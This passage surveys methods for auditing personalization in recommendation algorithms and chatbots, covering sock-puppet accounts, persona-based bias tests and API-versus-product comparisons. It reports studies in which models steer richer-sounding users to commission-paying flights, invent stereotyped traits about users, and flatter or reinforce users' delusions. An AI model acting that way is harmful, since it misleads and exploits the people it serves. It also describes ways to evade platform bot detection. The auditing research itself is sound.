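Most earlier sock puppets followed scripts. Some only watched a set list of videos or followed set accounts before recording what the platform recommended. Others clicked according to simple rules. Many audits using these sock puppets studied YouTube because it offered software tools for tracing its recommendations. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, notes that YouTube no longer offers these tools.

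The YouTube results conflict. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) summarizes early work in which chains of recommendations led toward extreme videos and more recent work in which they led toward popular, moderate ones. YouTube may have changed, but the results also depend on how the fake accounts are scripted. An account that always clicks the top recommendation shows where those recommendations lead, but a person with other interests may end up elsewhere.

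To separate the algorithm's effect from the user's own choices, an auditor needs to know what the account would have seen without recommendations. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes a 2024 audit in which some fake accounts built their networks using the platform's "Who to Follow" list and others built them without it. The difference between the networks measured the list's effect. X's Following feed gave Morosini and colleagues a similar comparison, but it was imperfect because the agents had chosen whom to follow from a page of X's own suggestions.

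Pecher and colleagues ran 68 accounts on TikTok in September 2025 and January 2026. Most accounts took one side on flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics. On the first day, each account searched for its topic and watched videos that matched its views. For the next 9 or 15 days, it used TikTok's main feed. GPT-4.1 judged each video's relevance and stance from its description and a transcript of the sound. Unlike in the study of X, a fixed rule then determined the reaction. If the video matched the account's interests, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, it skipped the video.

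TikTok adapted much more strongly to an interest in cooking, the neutral comparison, than to the disputed topics other than US politics. On vaccines and climate change, it tended to move accounts toward neutral videos. On US politics, the feeds drifted toward left-leaning videos. Earlier audits had found that TikTok pushed accounts to the right, in one case even accounts that began with left-leaning videos.

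Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the drift to the left. The audits also used different accounts and different rules for reacting to videos, so the results don't show that TikTok changed its algorithm. Each of the two main groups had only four accounts per topic and stance, so one odd account could have visibly affected the results. The accounts expressed their views through what they watched, so the audit measured TikTok's response to behavior and can't show how TikTok uses a person's age or gender.

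If TikTok shows two accounts the same videos, it may not have detected that they behave differently. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) therefore checked for this before its main test. It trained 25 accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning channels, which it had paired so that both sides had similar numbers of followers. It then examined about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether TikTok had inferred the account's politics. The auditors collected these recommendations without letting the videos autoplay, since watching them might have changed the account's profile.

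*Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each sock puppet only once so that one test could not influence the next. Its computers were in the country, whereas the studies by Morosini and Pecher used rented internet addresses to make accounts appear to be elsewhere.

An auditor can also test the controls that platforms offer. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used sock puppets on TikTok's phone app to study features such as the "Not Interested" button. Earlier audits had mostly used the website. Some users had complained that the button did little. The paper points out that an audit might detect a real effect that is much smaller than users expect. If pressing the button cut unwanted videos from 20% of a feed to 18%, a large enough audit would detect the reduction, but most users would probably still say the button didn't work.

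### Suspension and cost

Platforms try to find and remove fake accounts. To avoid detection, Morosini and colleagues created the accounts at different times, added humanlike pauses between actions, started sessions at random times and gave each account an internet address in the right state. X still locked some accounts until they confirmed an email address, which the researchers did with software. Only 9.7% of the accounts were active for at least 21 days. Accounts dropped out at similar rates whichever signal had been changed, so the dropouts probably didn't bias the comparisons. TikTok banned none of Pecher's 68 accounts.

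A platform might also leave a suspected bot active but show it different material. The auditor would then be measuring how the platform treats suspected bots, and might never know. This is a form of the problem in the previous section, where a company recognizes an audit and changes its answers.

Using sock puppets costs less than recruiting people, but the study of X still needed hundreds of internet addresses and email inboxes, and a call to a language model for each post. Researchers also have to rebuild the software for each platform, because each has its own pages and sign-up process.

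### The law on researchers' fake accounts

In the United States, the main criminal risk came from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or in excess of it. If a website's terms of service define what is authorized, a researcher who signs up under a false name could be committing a crime. Sandvig, three other researchers and a nonprofit publisher challenged the law in 2016. By 2020 only the claim by Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove remained. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and job postings to test whether hiring websites discriminate by race or gender.

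On March 27, 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Judge John Bates reasoned that these terms are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they don't give people adequate warning of what is criminal. Enforcing them through criminal law would also let website owners decide what counts as a crime. Under his reading, a person accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing a barrier that checks identity, such as a password. Researchers who log in to their own test accounts with passwords they created do not bypass such a barrier.

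The holding dates from 2020 and is narrower than Morosini and colleagues suggest when they describe the case as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate terms of service. The court did issue an earlier ruling in 2018. The 2020 holding concerns one criminal statute and expressly leaves open civil liability under other laws, so a platform might still sue. Because the planned research was not criminal, the court dismissed the case as moot and never decided whether the First Amendment protects such research. It also did not decide what happens after a website sends a researcher a cease-and-desist letter. The decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) notes.

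Sock-puppet audits raise ethical questions whether or not they are legal, because they deceive the platform and some waste the time of real people, such as an employer who reads a fictitious application. Sandvig and colleagues argue that this is acceptable only when the research question is important enough. Wilson and Mislove planned to label their postings and profiles as fake to avoid misleading real job seekers and employers.

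### Chatbot accounts with long histories

Morosini and colleagues say their method works wherever a platform serves a sequence of items to an account, visible signals affect those items, and an auditor can run many accounts and log the results. A chatbot with memory could meet the last two conditions. But it doesn't serve anything until the user writes a message, so the account's policy would have to cover what the user asks as well as how the user reacts. An auditor could send the same messages from every account, which would make the accounts easy to compare but the conversations unnatural. If a language model wrote the messages instead, the conversations would be more realistic, but the histories would soon differ in many ways.

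With a chatbot, it would also be harder to separate a signal such as age from the user's behavior. On X, users enter their birth date on a form, but a chatbot may learn a user's age from a remark in a conversation, which is part of the user's behavior. An auditor could send the same 200 messages from two accounts, except for one message that gives the user's age as 25 in the first account and 60 in the second. The auditor would then have to check that the chatbot had stored the age, much as auditors check that TikTok has inferred an account's politics. ChatGPT's memory summary could help with this check, though it is incomplete.

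The auditor could ask the same question from each account with memory on and with memory off. The memory-off answer would serve as the equivalent of the Following feed, and the difference between the two answers would show what memory added. If the question went into the account's history, it could affect later answers, so it would be safest to use each account for only one test.

That would require many accounts because a chatbot's replies are partly random. Two accounts that sent identical messages would still have different conversations, and the chatbot might remember different things from them. Asking the same question a thousand times from one account would measure that account's memory precisely, but an auditor would learn little about the memory of other accounts.

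Long histories also take time to build. The longest-running account on X was active for 23 days, while a real user may have talked to a chatbot for years. An auditor could send several years' worth of messages in a week, but the dates would be wrong and the company might notice the traffic. If the auditor went slowly, the developer could replace the model before the test began. Some features require payment, so an audit of Claude's chat search with 1,000 accounts would need 1,000 subscriptions for as long as it ran.

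## Chatbot tests with described users

Building a long chat history for every fake account takes time, so many researchers describe the user in the prompt instead. In these persona-based tests, they give a model the same request with different cues about who is asking and compare the answers. They usually send the prompts directly to the model, so they need no accounts and can collect thousands of answers cheaply.

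*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these tests with an older kind in which the model judges someone other than the user. For example, a researcher might ask a model to summarize a man's résumé and a woman's. The model could treat both résumés fairly and still give vaguer career advice to female users. The paper's framework builds on OpenAI's name-swapping study on real chats, which a later section covers.

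### Three kinds of cue

Abeliuk and colleagues sort cues by how openly they identify the user. Implicit markers, such as names and places, require the model to infer who the user is, and they often suggest several traits at once. The name María Quispe suggests both an ethnicity and a social class, so a test that uses only this name can't show which one the model responded to.

Writing style and dialect are also implicit, but they appear in everything a person types. Stated identity is the most explicit kind of cue, as in "I was diagnosed with depression" or "I go to church". A chatbot's memory can contain all three kinds: the user's name, old messages in the user's style, and facts the user has mentioned.

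Style is the hardest cue to test because changing it means changing the wording of the request. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) uses complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. Two language models were told to preserve every fact while rewriting each complaint in 36 styles, which combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of wealth and status. If a rewrite dropped a fact anyway, the effect of the missing fact could look like discrimination. A model's idea of how a poor, rural person writes might also be a caricature.

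The researchers explored 2,000 complaints, then settled on an analysis and ran it once on 1,000 new ones, so they couldn't choose the analysis to suit the result.

### Salary advice for Ruth and Daniel

An auditor might want to test whether a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men. Abeliuk and colleagues give five principles for designing such a test.

Semantic equivalence requires the prompts to carry the same information apart from the cue. The auditor can therefore repeat the request word for word: "I'm a nurse with five years' experience, and a hospital in Chicago has offered me a job. What salary should I ask for?" Only the sentence before it changes, from "My name is Ruth" to "My name is Daniel".

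Ecological validity requires cues that real users give, such as a name, which ChatGPT may take from the user's account. Realistic interaction design requires conversations like those real users have. People ask chatbots about salaries, but they also ask follow-up questions, and a small difference in the first answer could grow over several turns.

In multi-signal analysis, the auditor varies cues both separately and together. By adding "I have two children" to half of the prompts for each name, the auditor can test whether mentioning children changes the advice more for Ruth than for Daniel.

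The fifth principle, diverse outcome measurement, matters because a chatbot could recommend the same salary to both users and still encourage only one of them to negotiate. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest five groups of measures:

| Group | What it measures | Example for salary advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical quality | How rich and elaborate the language is | Range of vocabulary |
| Stance and framing | How positive, cautious or confident the answer is | Use of "perhaps" or "definitely" |
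| Content coverage | What the answer includes or leaves out | Whether it mentions a signing bonus |
| Factual consistency | Whether stated facts change with the user | The typical pay it quotes for a nurse |
| Scalar outcomes | Any number it recommends | The salary to ask for |

As with subgroups, the auditor should choose the measures before seeing any answers.

Comparing only Ruth and Daniel isn't enough, because Ruth may also sound older than Daniel. So the auditor picks ten women's names and ten men's, matched as closely as possible for age and class, and writes requests for 40 different jobs. The auditor collects three answers to each prompt, which also show the noise floor, for a total of 20 × 40 × 3 = 2,400 answers, and then averages the 120 answers for each name. The jobs are the same for every name, so differences in pay between jobs cancel out.

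Suppose the women's names average $70,400 and the men's $71,000, and names of the same gender vary with a standard deviation of $500. The standard error of the gap is 500 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about $224, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about $130 to $1,070. The auditor has fairly good evidence of a gap but knows little about its size.

If the auditor had compared only Ruth and Daniel, the same $600 gap would have been very weak evidence of a gender difference. With this much variation between names, two names of the same gender would differ by at least $600 about 40% of the time. Collecting more answers for the same two names wouldn't fix this.

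The auditor should also ask each question without a name, to see whether women get less than an unnamed user or men get more. Changing five years' experience to fifteen would show whether the chatbot responds to things that ought to matter.

### A test with Chilean names

Abeliuk and colleagues ran a test like this in Spanish. They wrote 27 requests for advice, three in each of nine areas such as health, law, travel and employment. One was "I want to get promoted at work. What should I do?" Each prompt began with "Mi nombre es" ("My name is") and a full name. They tested GPT-4o mini, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3.6-27B.

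To test gender, the study used 20 first names not strongly associated with class. To test social status, it combined four first names with 59 surnames to make 118 profiles. Nayareth and Byron were the low-status first names, and Agustina and Agustín were the high-status ones.

Most of the overall effects were small and not statistically significant. Employment advice from GPT-4o mini showed the clearest differences by status. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning more for high-status names:

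| Measure | Effect of a high-status name |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | +0.48 |
| Complexity of sentence structure | +0.33 |
| Helpfulness, as scored by another model | +0.26 |
| Cautious words, such as "perhaps" | −0.23 |
| Emphatic words, such as "definitely" | −0.27 |

An effect of 0.26 is modest. If the helpfulness scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen answer to a high-status name would score higher than one to a low-status name about 57% of the time. Some effects also depended on gender. The gap in sentence complexity rose to 0.69 among men but was not significant among women.

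The direction varied between models. Qwen-2.5 was more positive toward low-status names by 0.37 standard deviations, and Qwen-3.6 showed no significant differences in tone or confidence. The study therefore doesn't support a general claim that chatbots are warmer to people who sound rich.

Some of the individual effects are also open to doubt. With a dozen measures, nine areas and three models, there could be more than 300 comparisons for status alone, and about 16 of those would be significant by chance at the 5% level. The sentiment result for GPT-4o mini (p < 0.001) is less likely to be due to chance than the helpfulness result (p < 0.05). Helpfulness is also hard to score. The scoring model's ratings correlated at 0.42 with the average human rating, and pairs of human raters correlated with each other at only 0.15 on average.

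The status test used only one first name for each combination of gender and status. As with Ruth and Daniel, part of the difference could therefore be due to something about the name Nayareth other than the class it suggests. Abeliuk and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of the method and don't claim that they hold for other models or countries.

### Facts that change with the user

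A one-sentence description of a user may be little more than a stereotype. One way to avoid this is to use real people's words. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from PRISM, the collection also used in the tests of personalized reward models. They placed each conversation before each test question, as if the same person had gone on to ask it, and compared the answers by the person's age, gender, ethnicity and other traits.

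The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. The right answer was meant to be the same for every user, and a doctor checked the medical questions for this. The models were a 70-billion-parameter Llama3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers directly read the probability the model assigned to each answer, which avoided random variation between repeated answers.

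Kearney and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of questions on which two groups got significantly different answers, and bias, a consistent lean in one direction across all the questions on a topic. Llama3 gave Black and White users significantly different answers to just under half of the medical questions. On some topics, the models were sensitive to a trait on more than half of the questions.

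These percentages can make the effect sound larger than it is. Each comparison used thousands of conversations, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For the medical and legal topics, the researchers also kept the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small nudge has the most effect. The largest consistent gap in salary advice was just over $400.

Some of the differences would still matter if they appeared in a real service. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although eligibility did not depend on gender. Older users got lower salary recommendations than younger ones and were less likely to be advised to see a doctor about the same symptoms.

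The title attributes the differences to the way people talk, but the experiment can't separate style from content. People of different ages may have chosen different subjects, and many of the conversations were about values or controversies. Some users may have said who they were. Abeliuk and colleagues mention a later study that found models struggle to infer a person's traits from realistic histories, and that the topic of conversation can stand in for the group. The results still show that conversations from different groups lead to different answers.

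### Different cues for the same group

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit's results depend on how the auditor conveys a user's traits to the model. The study used seven models, ten personas and more than 10 million answers. Each persona had one trait, either an age, a gender or an ethnicity. The researchers conveyed it in six ways. They put a name or an explicit statement in either the system prompt or the user's message, or they supplied a past conversation, either real or written by a language model.

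The researchers used eight tasks, including the five topics from Kearney and colleagues, and three traits, which gave 24 comparisons for each cue. A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in one of the 24 comparisons, a real conversation in nine, and an explicit statement in the user's message in 20. So an auditor who used only names might report that the models treat everyone alike, while one who used explicit statements would report differences in most comparisons.

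Which groups got different answers also depended on the cue. Real conversations made a difference in nine cases, and in only two of those did any other cue produce exactly the same pattern. In 12 of the 15 cases where real conversations made no significant difference, at least one other cue did. Yet the correlations between cues were very high, from 0.91 to 0.96, probably because the answers depend far more on the question than on the user. The overall results can therefore match closely even when the cues produce different small gaps between groups.

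Two studies found opposite effects of a user's age. Kearney and colleagues found that models recommended lower salaries to older people when the cue was a real conversation. Weeber and colleagues drew on the same set of questions, but people who explicitly stated an older age got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher. Those users were also more likely to be told to see a doctor, by more than 10 percentage points, again the opposite of the earlier finding. The two studies used different models, so the cue may not be the only cause of the difference.

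Weeber and colleagues think that a model may take a user's explicit statement about themselves as a request to use that information. Someone who writes "I am 60" before asking about a salary seems to want an answer for a 60-year-old. They warn that tests with such statements may exaggerate how much a chatbot personalizes its answers in ordinary use.

Explicit statements can still be useful. A stated age in the system prompt reasonably imitates a memory feature that stores facts about the user, while a past conversation better imitates a feature that searches old chats. The auditor should choose the cue that most resembles what the product gives the model. A real account would be closer still, and the next section compares real accounts with described users.

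Conversations written by language models are a poor substitute for real ones. Along with names in the user's message, they moved the answers furthest from those given with no persona. Weeber and colleagues also cite research showing that personas written by models overuse racial markers and coded language. The researchers used only five real conversations for each persona and did not control their content, so a difference between two groups might come from the particular conversations used. Weeber and colleagues recommend using several cues and being wary of any claim that rests on one.

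### Traits that models invent

A model can also add details about a user that it was never told. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat spilled the coffee. From these three facts, a model may write that the user is single, lives in a minimalist apartment and likes indie rock.

Their benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 personas, each with three such facts. A third of the personas fit common stereotypes, a third go against them (for example, a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting), and the rest do neither. Twelve models each did six tasks for every persona, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the person's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted every claim about the user into one of four classes. A grounded claim repeats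 a given fact, and a reasonable claim follows from one by a single common-sense inference. A stereotyped claim relies on what people of that kind are supposed to be like, and a fabricated claim has no basis.

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two classes:

(stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

If a model makes 20 claims about Ruth, of which two are stereotyped and six are fabricated, then 40% of its claims go too far. Across the 12 models, this rate ranged from 35% to 49% and averaged 41.6%. About three-quarters of the claims that went too far were fabricated. Sun and colleagues checked the sorting against a human's labels for 400 claims, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim went too far.

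The choice of tasks explains only part of this. A model asked to describe an apartment it knows nothing about can hardly avoid making things up, and the user might expect it to, but the benchmark still counts these inventions. The rate was 59% for the most imaginative tasks and still 27% for the most concrete ones.

Models went too far in 44.8% of claims about stereotypical personas and 37.0% of claims about personas that defied stereotypes. All 12 models did so more often for the stereotypical personas. An auditor who tested only typical nurses and engineers would have overestimated how often this happens to other users.

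For an audit, the main concern is that a chatbot might save its guesses about a user and use them later. In one trial, Sun and colleagues had the models update a profile of the user over eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the 12 models kept adding inferred traits at a steady rate, roughly 5 to 15 a round, and the fastest rarely removed any. However, the researchers tested only two personas and told the models to preserve existing entries.

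Asking models to check their own claims doesn't help an auditor much in comparing them. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 48.7%. The judge tended to flag more claims from models that flagged fewer of their own, though with only 12 models this pattern could be due to chance.

### Cues that are relevant to the request

Some cues may warrant a different answer. Weeber and colleagues point out that tiredness and nausea can be symptoms of a heart attack in women, so a chatbot might have good reason to treat a woman's question as more urgent. They argue that their conclusion still holds, because if women should get different advice, they should get it whether the chatbot learns their gender from a name or from a statement.

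*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, varied the apparent income of users who asked a flight-booking assistant for a recommendation. The assistant had a conflict of interest because its system prompt asked it to favor certain airlines that paid the company a commission, though the prompt left the decision to the model. The model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Details in the request, such as the user's occupation, suggested that the user was rich or poor. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, user type and reasoning setting.

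Across 23 models, the assistant recommended the expensive flight to an average of 64.1% of the richer-sounding users and 48.6% of the poorer-sounding ones. Reasoning before answering widened the gap, raising the rate for richer users by 17.5 percentage points and lowering it for poorer users by 9.0, although the decrease could be due to chance. An auditor who tested the models only with reasoning off would have seen a smaller gap.

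The paper's figures for how often one model, Gemini 3 Pro, recommended the expensive flight are inconsistent. The introduction gives rates of 74% for richer users and 27% for poorer ones, and Ryan Liu, a co-author, repeated them in an interview with Yashee for the *Indian Express*. But the results section gives a rate of 0% for poorer users and a gap of 57 points. It also gives an average of 37%, which would fit 74% and 0% but not 74% and 27%. In every version, Gemini recommended the flight much more often to richer users, but the size of the gap is unclear.

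Is this difference unfair? Wu and colleagues represent the value of a purchase to the user as

U = V − c/w

where V is what the product is worth to the user, c is its price and w is the user's wealth. Suppose the sponsored flight costs $300 more. That is 10% of the wealth of someone with $3,000 but only 0.2% for someone with $150,000, so the bad recommendation does far more harm to the poorer user. A model that steers poorer users toward the cheap flight is responding to something relevant.

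But the richer user gains nothing from the expensive flight either. Wealth affects how much a bad recommendation hurts a user, but the same flight is the better deal for both. Liu told Yashee that in a few settings the pattern reversed and poorer users fared worse. He also worried that people might start pretending to be poor to get better offers.

The size of the problem depends on how users ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that adding about thirty tokens to the user's prompt removed the bias toward sponsored products in every model, except for products that would harm the user. A persona-based test with one fixed request could miss this, so an auditor should try several phrasings as well as several cues.

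### Whether results carry over to other models and prompts

Developers replace their models often, so an auditor wants to know how much of an old result still applies. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined seven small open models, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The prompts described a person and a situation and offered two answers, A and B. The researchers varied 57 attributes of the person, such as age or tolerance for risk, one at a time.

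They measured the effect of an attribute as a difference in log odds:

d = log[p₁(A)/p₁(B)] − log[p₂(A)/p₂(B)]

p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities of choosing A for two values of the attribute. If the model chooses A 80% of the time for a cautious person and 50% of the time for a bold one, d is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.39. If training raises d to 2.77, the effect has doubled, which Zhou and colleagues call a gain of 2.

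Training multiplied different effects by different amounts. In the OLMo-3 model, it strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. For this model, separate multipliers learned from 181 questions predicted the answers to 45 new questions slightly better than a single multiplier did, with the typical error falling from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds.

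Gains learned from one model were of little use for another. Even after rescaling to suit the new model, they predicted worse than a single gain in 40 of 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but gave no significant benefit. The old gains also worked less well when the prompt was reworded. In all six models tested, gains relearned from the new wording predicted better than the rescaled old ones. Changing only the examples in the prompt often worsened predictions less.

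These experiments bear on audits only indirectly. The prompts asked the models to answer as the person described, whereas a chatbot replies to that person. The models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the much larger ones in commercial products may behave differently. Zhou and colleagues also found that a model that reacts more strongly to a persona doesn't necessarily imitate real people better. In comparisons with human surveys, the more responsive version sometimes matched people's answers less closely, mostly because its own were too extreme.

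Still, the results suggest that last year's audit may not describe this year's model, even if the two models seem to respond to users in similar ways. Repeating a small audit needn't be expensive. Abeliuk and colleagues spent about $15 to get answers from three models and about $26 to have other models score them.

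## Testing the bare model and testing the product

Many of the tests in the previous section sent prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets programmers use a model in their own software. Through an API, the model usually works from the prompt alone. Someone who opens ChatGPT in a browser also gets OpenAI's system prompt, web search, safety filters and perhaps a memory. Auditors prefer the API because it is easier to automate and control, but it is a good substitute only if its answers predict what people see in the product.

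### The same prompts in 800 accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts many times through the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now several generations old, so the results apply to the products of 2025.

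Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, such as movies, restaurants or credit cards. For one of these, "What are some companies I might like?", the API answers included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% of the time, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. An auditor who tested only the API would have concluded that nearly everyone who asks this question hears about Tesla, when only about a third did.

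Users' answers were more varied than the API's on all nine prompts. One of the three measures of variety was entropy:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is option i's share of all the recommendations in 100 answers. If every answer named the same five companies, each share would be 1/5 and H would be ln 5, or 1.61. If all 500 recommendations were different, H would be ln 500, or 6.21.

The other four prompts came from benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Two were multiple-choice science questions from MMLU, and two asked for moral judgments. On one MMLU question, users between them received all four possible answers. But the researchers had deliberately picked benchmark questions on which the answers varied even through the API, so the result can't show how often a person's account changes the answer to an ordinary factual question.

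### How well simulated users match real ones

Recruiting 800 people is expensive, so Wang and colleagues also tried three kinds of simulated user. What they called "sock puppets" had no accounts and consisted only of text placed before the question. The text was either a random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT, a WildChat conversation that software chose for its similarity to the question, or a short written profile.

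Both kinds of simulated user with past conversations got less varied recommendations than real users. Simulated users with written profiles generally got the most varied recommendations, sometimes more varied than real users'. The way the researchers built the profiles may explain this. Each profile combined a random description, such as a mayor who wants better public health services in the village, with random statements such as "I'm retired. I have eight grandchildren." Some profiles may therefore have described very unusual people. Every profile also gave the model several personal facts, while a real account may contain none.

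Even if simulated and real users got equally varied answers, the answers could be completely different. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that other researchers use the published data to calibrate their simulated users. They also want developers to share anonymized profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble real users' profiles.

In a larger test with simulated users instead of real ones, each model answered 514 MMLU questions ten times with no history and once for each of ten simulated users. With random histories, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that had not appeared in its ten runs without history on 23% of the questions, and Gemini did so on 25%. With written profiles, the figures were 13% for GPT-4o mini and 22% for Gemini.

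The paper doesn't give a baseline for these percentages. One is needed because a second set of ten stateless runs would also have produced some new answers. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 5% of the time, the chance that it is absent from one set of ten and present in the next is 0.95¹⁰ × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 24%. Many of the 514 questions probably had no such occasional answer, so the true baseline is likely to be lower than 24%.

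The scores are better evidence that the added text mattered, because Gemini scored consistently lower with simulated users than in any of its stateless runs. Wang and colleagues report that the variation between simulated users was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. They say personalization could therefore reorder the ranking, but that would happen only if it affected some models more than others.

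### How much of the gap is personalization

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the API and users' accounts to personalization. But a chat product also has its own system prompt, may generate text with a different amount of randomness, and may have access to the user's location, which matters for a question about restaurants. It also may not use exactly the same model as the API.

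The study's procedure may have contributed too. According to the preprint, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT users were told to turn memory on and invited to fill in standing instructions. Some accounts may therefore have been more personalized than usual. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, only 800 finished.

Copying errors could also make answers look more varied. The researchers checked 50 links to participants' chats. Of the 32 that worked and led to the right question, 27 were correct, four contained earlier conversation and one had the wrong content. Errors on this scale could not have reduced Tesla's share from 93% to 35%.

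An auditor could separate the product's effect from the account's by also asking the question in the logged-out product. If logged-out ChatGPT recommended Tesla 90% of the time, nearly all of the gap would come from people's accounts, whereas at 40% most of it would come from the product. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison, but later studies have compared logged-out products with APIs on other questions.

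Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 multiple-choice questions to logged-out ChatGPT and to the API version of its default model, GPT-5.3 Instant. They asked each question three times by each route, with and without web search, and collected 4,812 answers. The table shows how often two answers to the same question disagreed:

| Questions | Two API answers | Two ChatGPT answers | One of each |
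|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias, no search | 8.9% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Social bias, with search | 12.8% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Safety, no search | 4.3% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
| Safety, with search | 8.7% | 5.9% | 11.3% |

The two middle columns show the noise floor. Changing the route added two or three percentage points to the larger of them, with no personalization involved. The effect is small, but multiple-choice questions leave little room for answers to differ. The cited sources differed far more. When Encarnación and colleagues pooled the three runs for each question, ChatGPT and the API shared only about 4% of their cited web pages.

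Some of that difference would appear between any two searches. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, measured this with 117 shopping questions that real people had written. They sent each question to a logged-out chatbot and then, a fraction of a second later, to the API. For two sets of websites A and B, the overlap is the number in both divided by the number in either:

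J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

| Comparison | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, asked twice | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, asked twice | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Chatbot and API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

Results differed between routes by more than the noise, although the noise was considerable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues don't claim that the route caused the difference, because they couldn't confirm which model logged-out ChatGPT was using.

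The products that ChatGPT recommended also changed from one request to the next, with an average overlap of 17.8%. At that rate, two lists of five products would have one or two in common. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products. Much of the variety that Wang and colleagues found among users could therefore be ordinary variation between requests. The two studies used different models and questions, so we can't subtract one result from the other.

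### Whether the product is more cautious

Developers can give a chat product safety measures that the API lacks. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, tested five chatbots with 30 questions related to suicide. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times through the consumer interface and 100 times through the API, which gave 30,000 responses. A response counted as direct if it gave specific information instead of refusing, offering only general safety language or redirecting the user to a crisis service.

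| Questions | Direct answers, API | Direct answers, product |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |

An auditor who used only the API would have overestimated how often the products answer the most dangerous questions, but testing only the products would have missed the risk to people who use other companies' apps built on the same APIs.

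The evidence on other sensitive subjects is weaker. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 statements about religion, politics, sexuality and other topics to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025. They conclude that the web versions consistently moderate their answers more than the APIs do, but the size of the difference depends heavily on who judged it. Human annotators rated ChatGPT's web answer as more moderated in three cases and its API answer in one, while the counts from a Claude model's ratings were 78 and five.

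For Gemini, the human counts were six and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate classifier labeled 89% of Gemini's API answers and 78% of its web answers as moderated, which contradicts the conclusion. Evaluators often disagreed about whether a cautionary remark counted as moderation. Cantor and colleagues had a clearer outcome to measure and far more responses.

The difference between the bare model and the product can also go in the opposite direction. In Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues' *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a language model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudoscientific ideas. It had 56 conversations with ChatGPT, each 20 turns long, covering 14 scenarios and two models, with each model tested both bare and in the product. Research assistants scored every reply for harmful behavior, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion,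 and for helpful behavior, such as pushing back.

ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as harmfully through the API as in the product, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the product. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per condition and the graders agreed only moderately. But the gaps were in opposite directions, so an auditor can't estimate how the product behaves by adjusting API results by a fixed amount. The researchers used temporary chats in the product, so they could not test the effect of memory.

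### News sources and licensing deals

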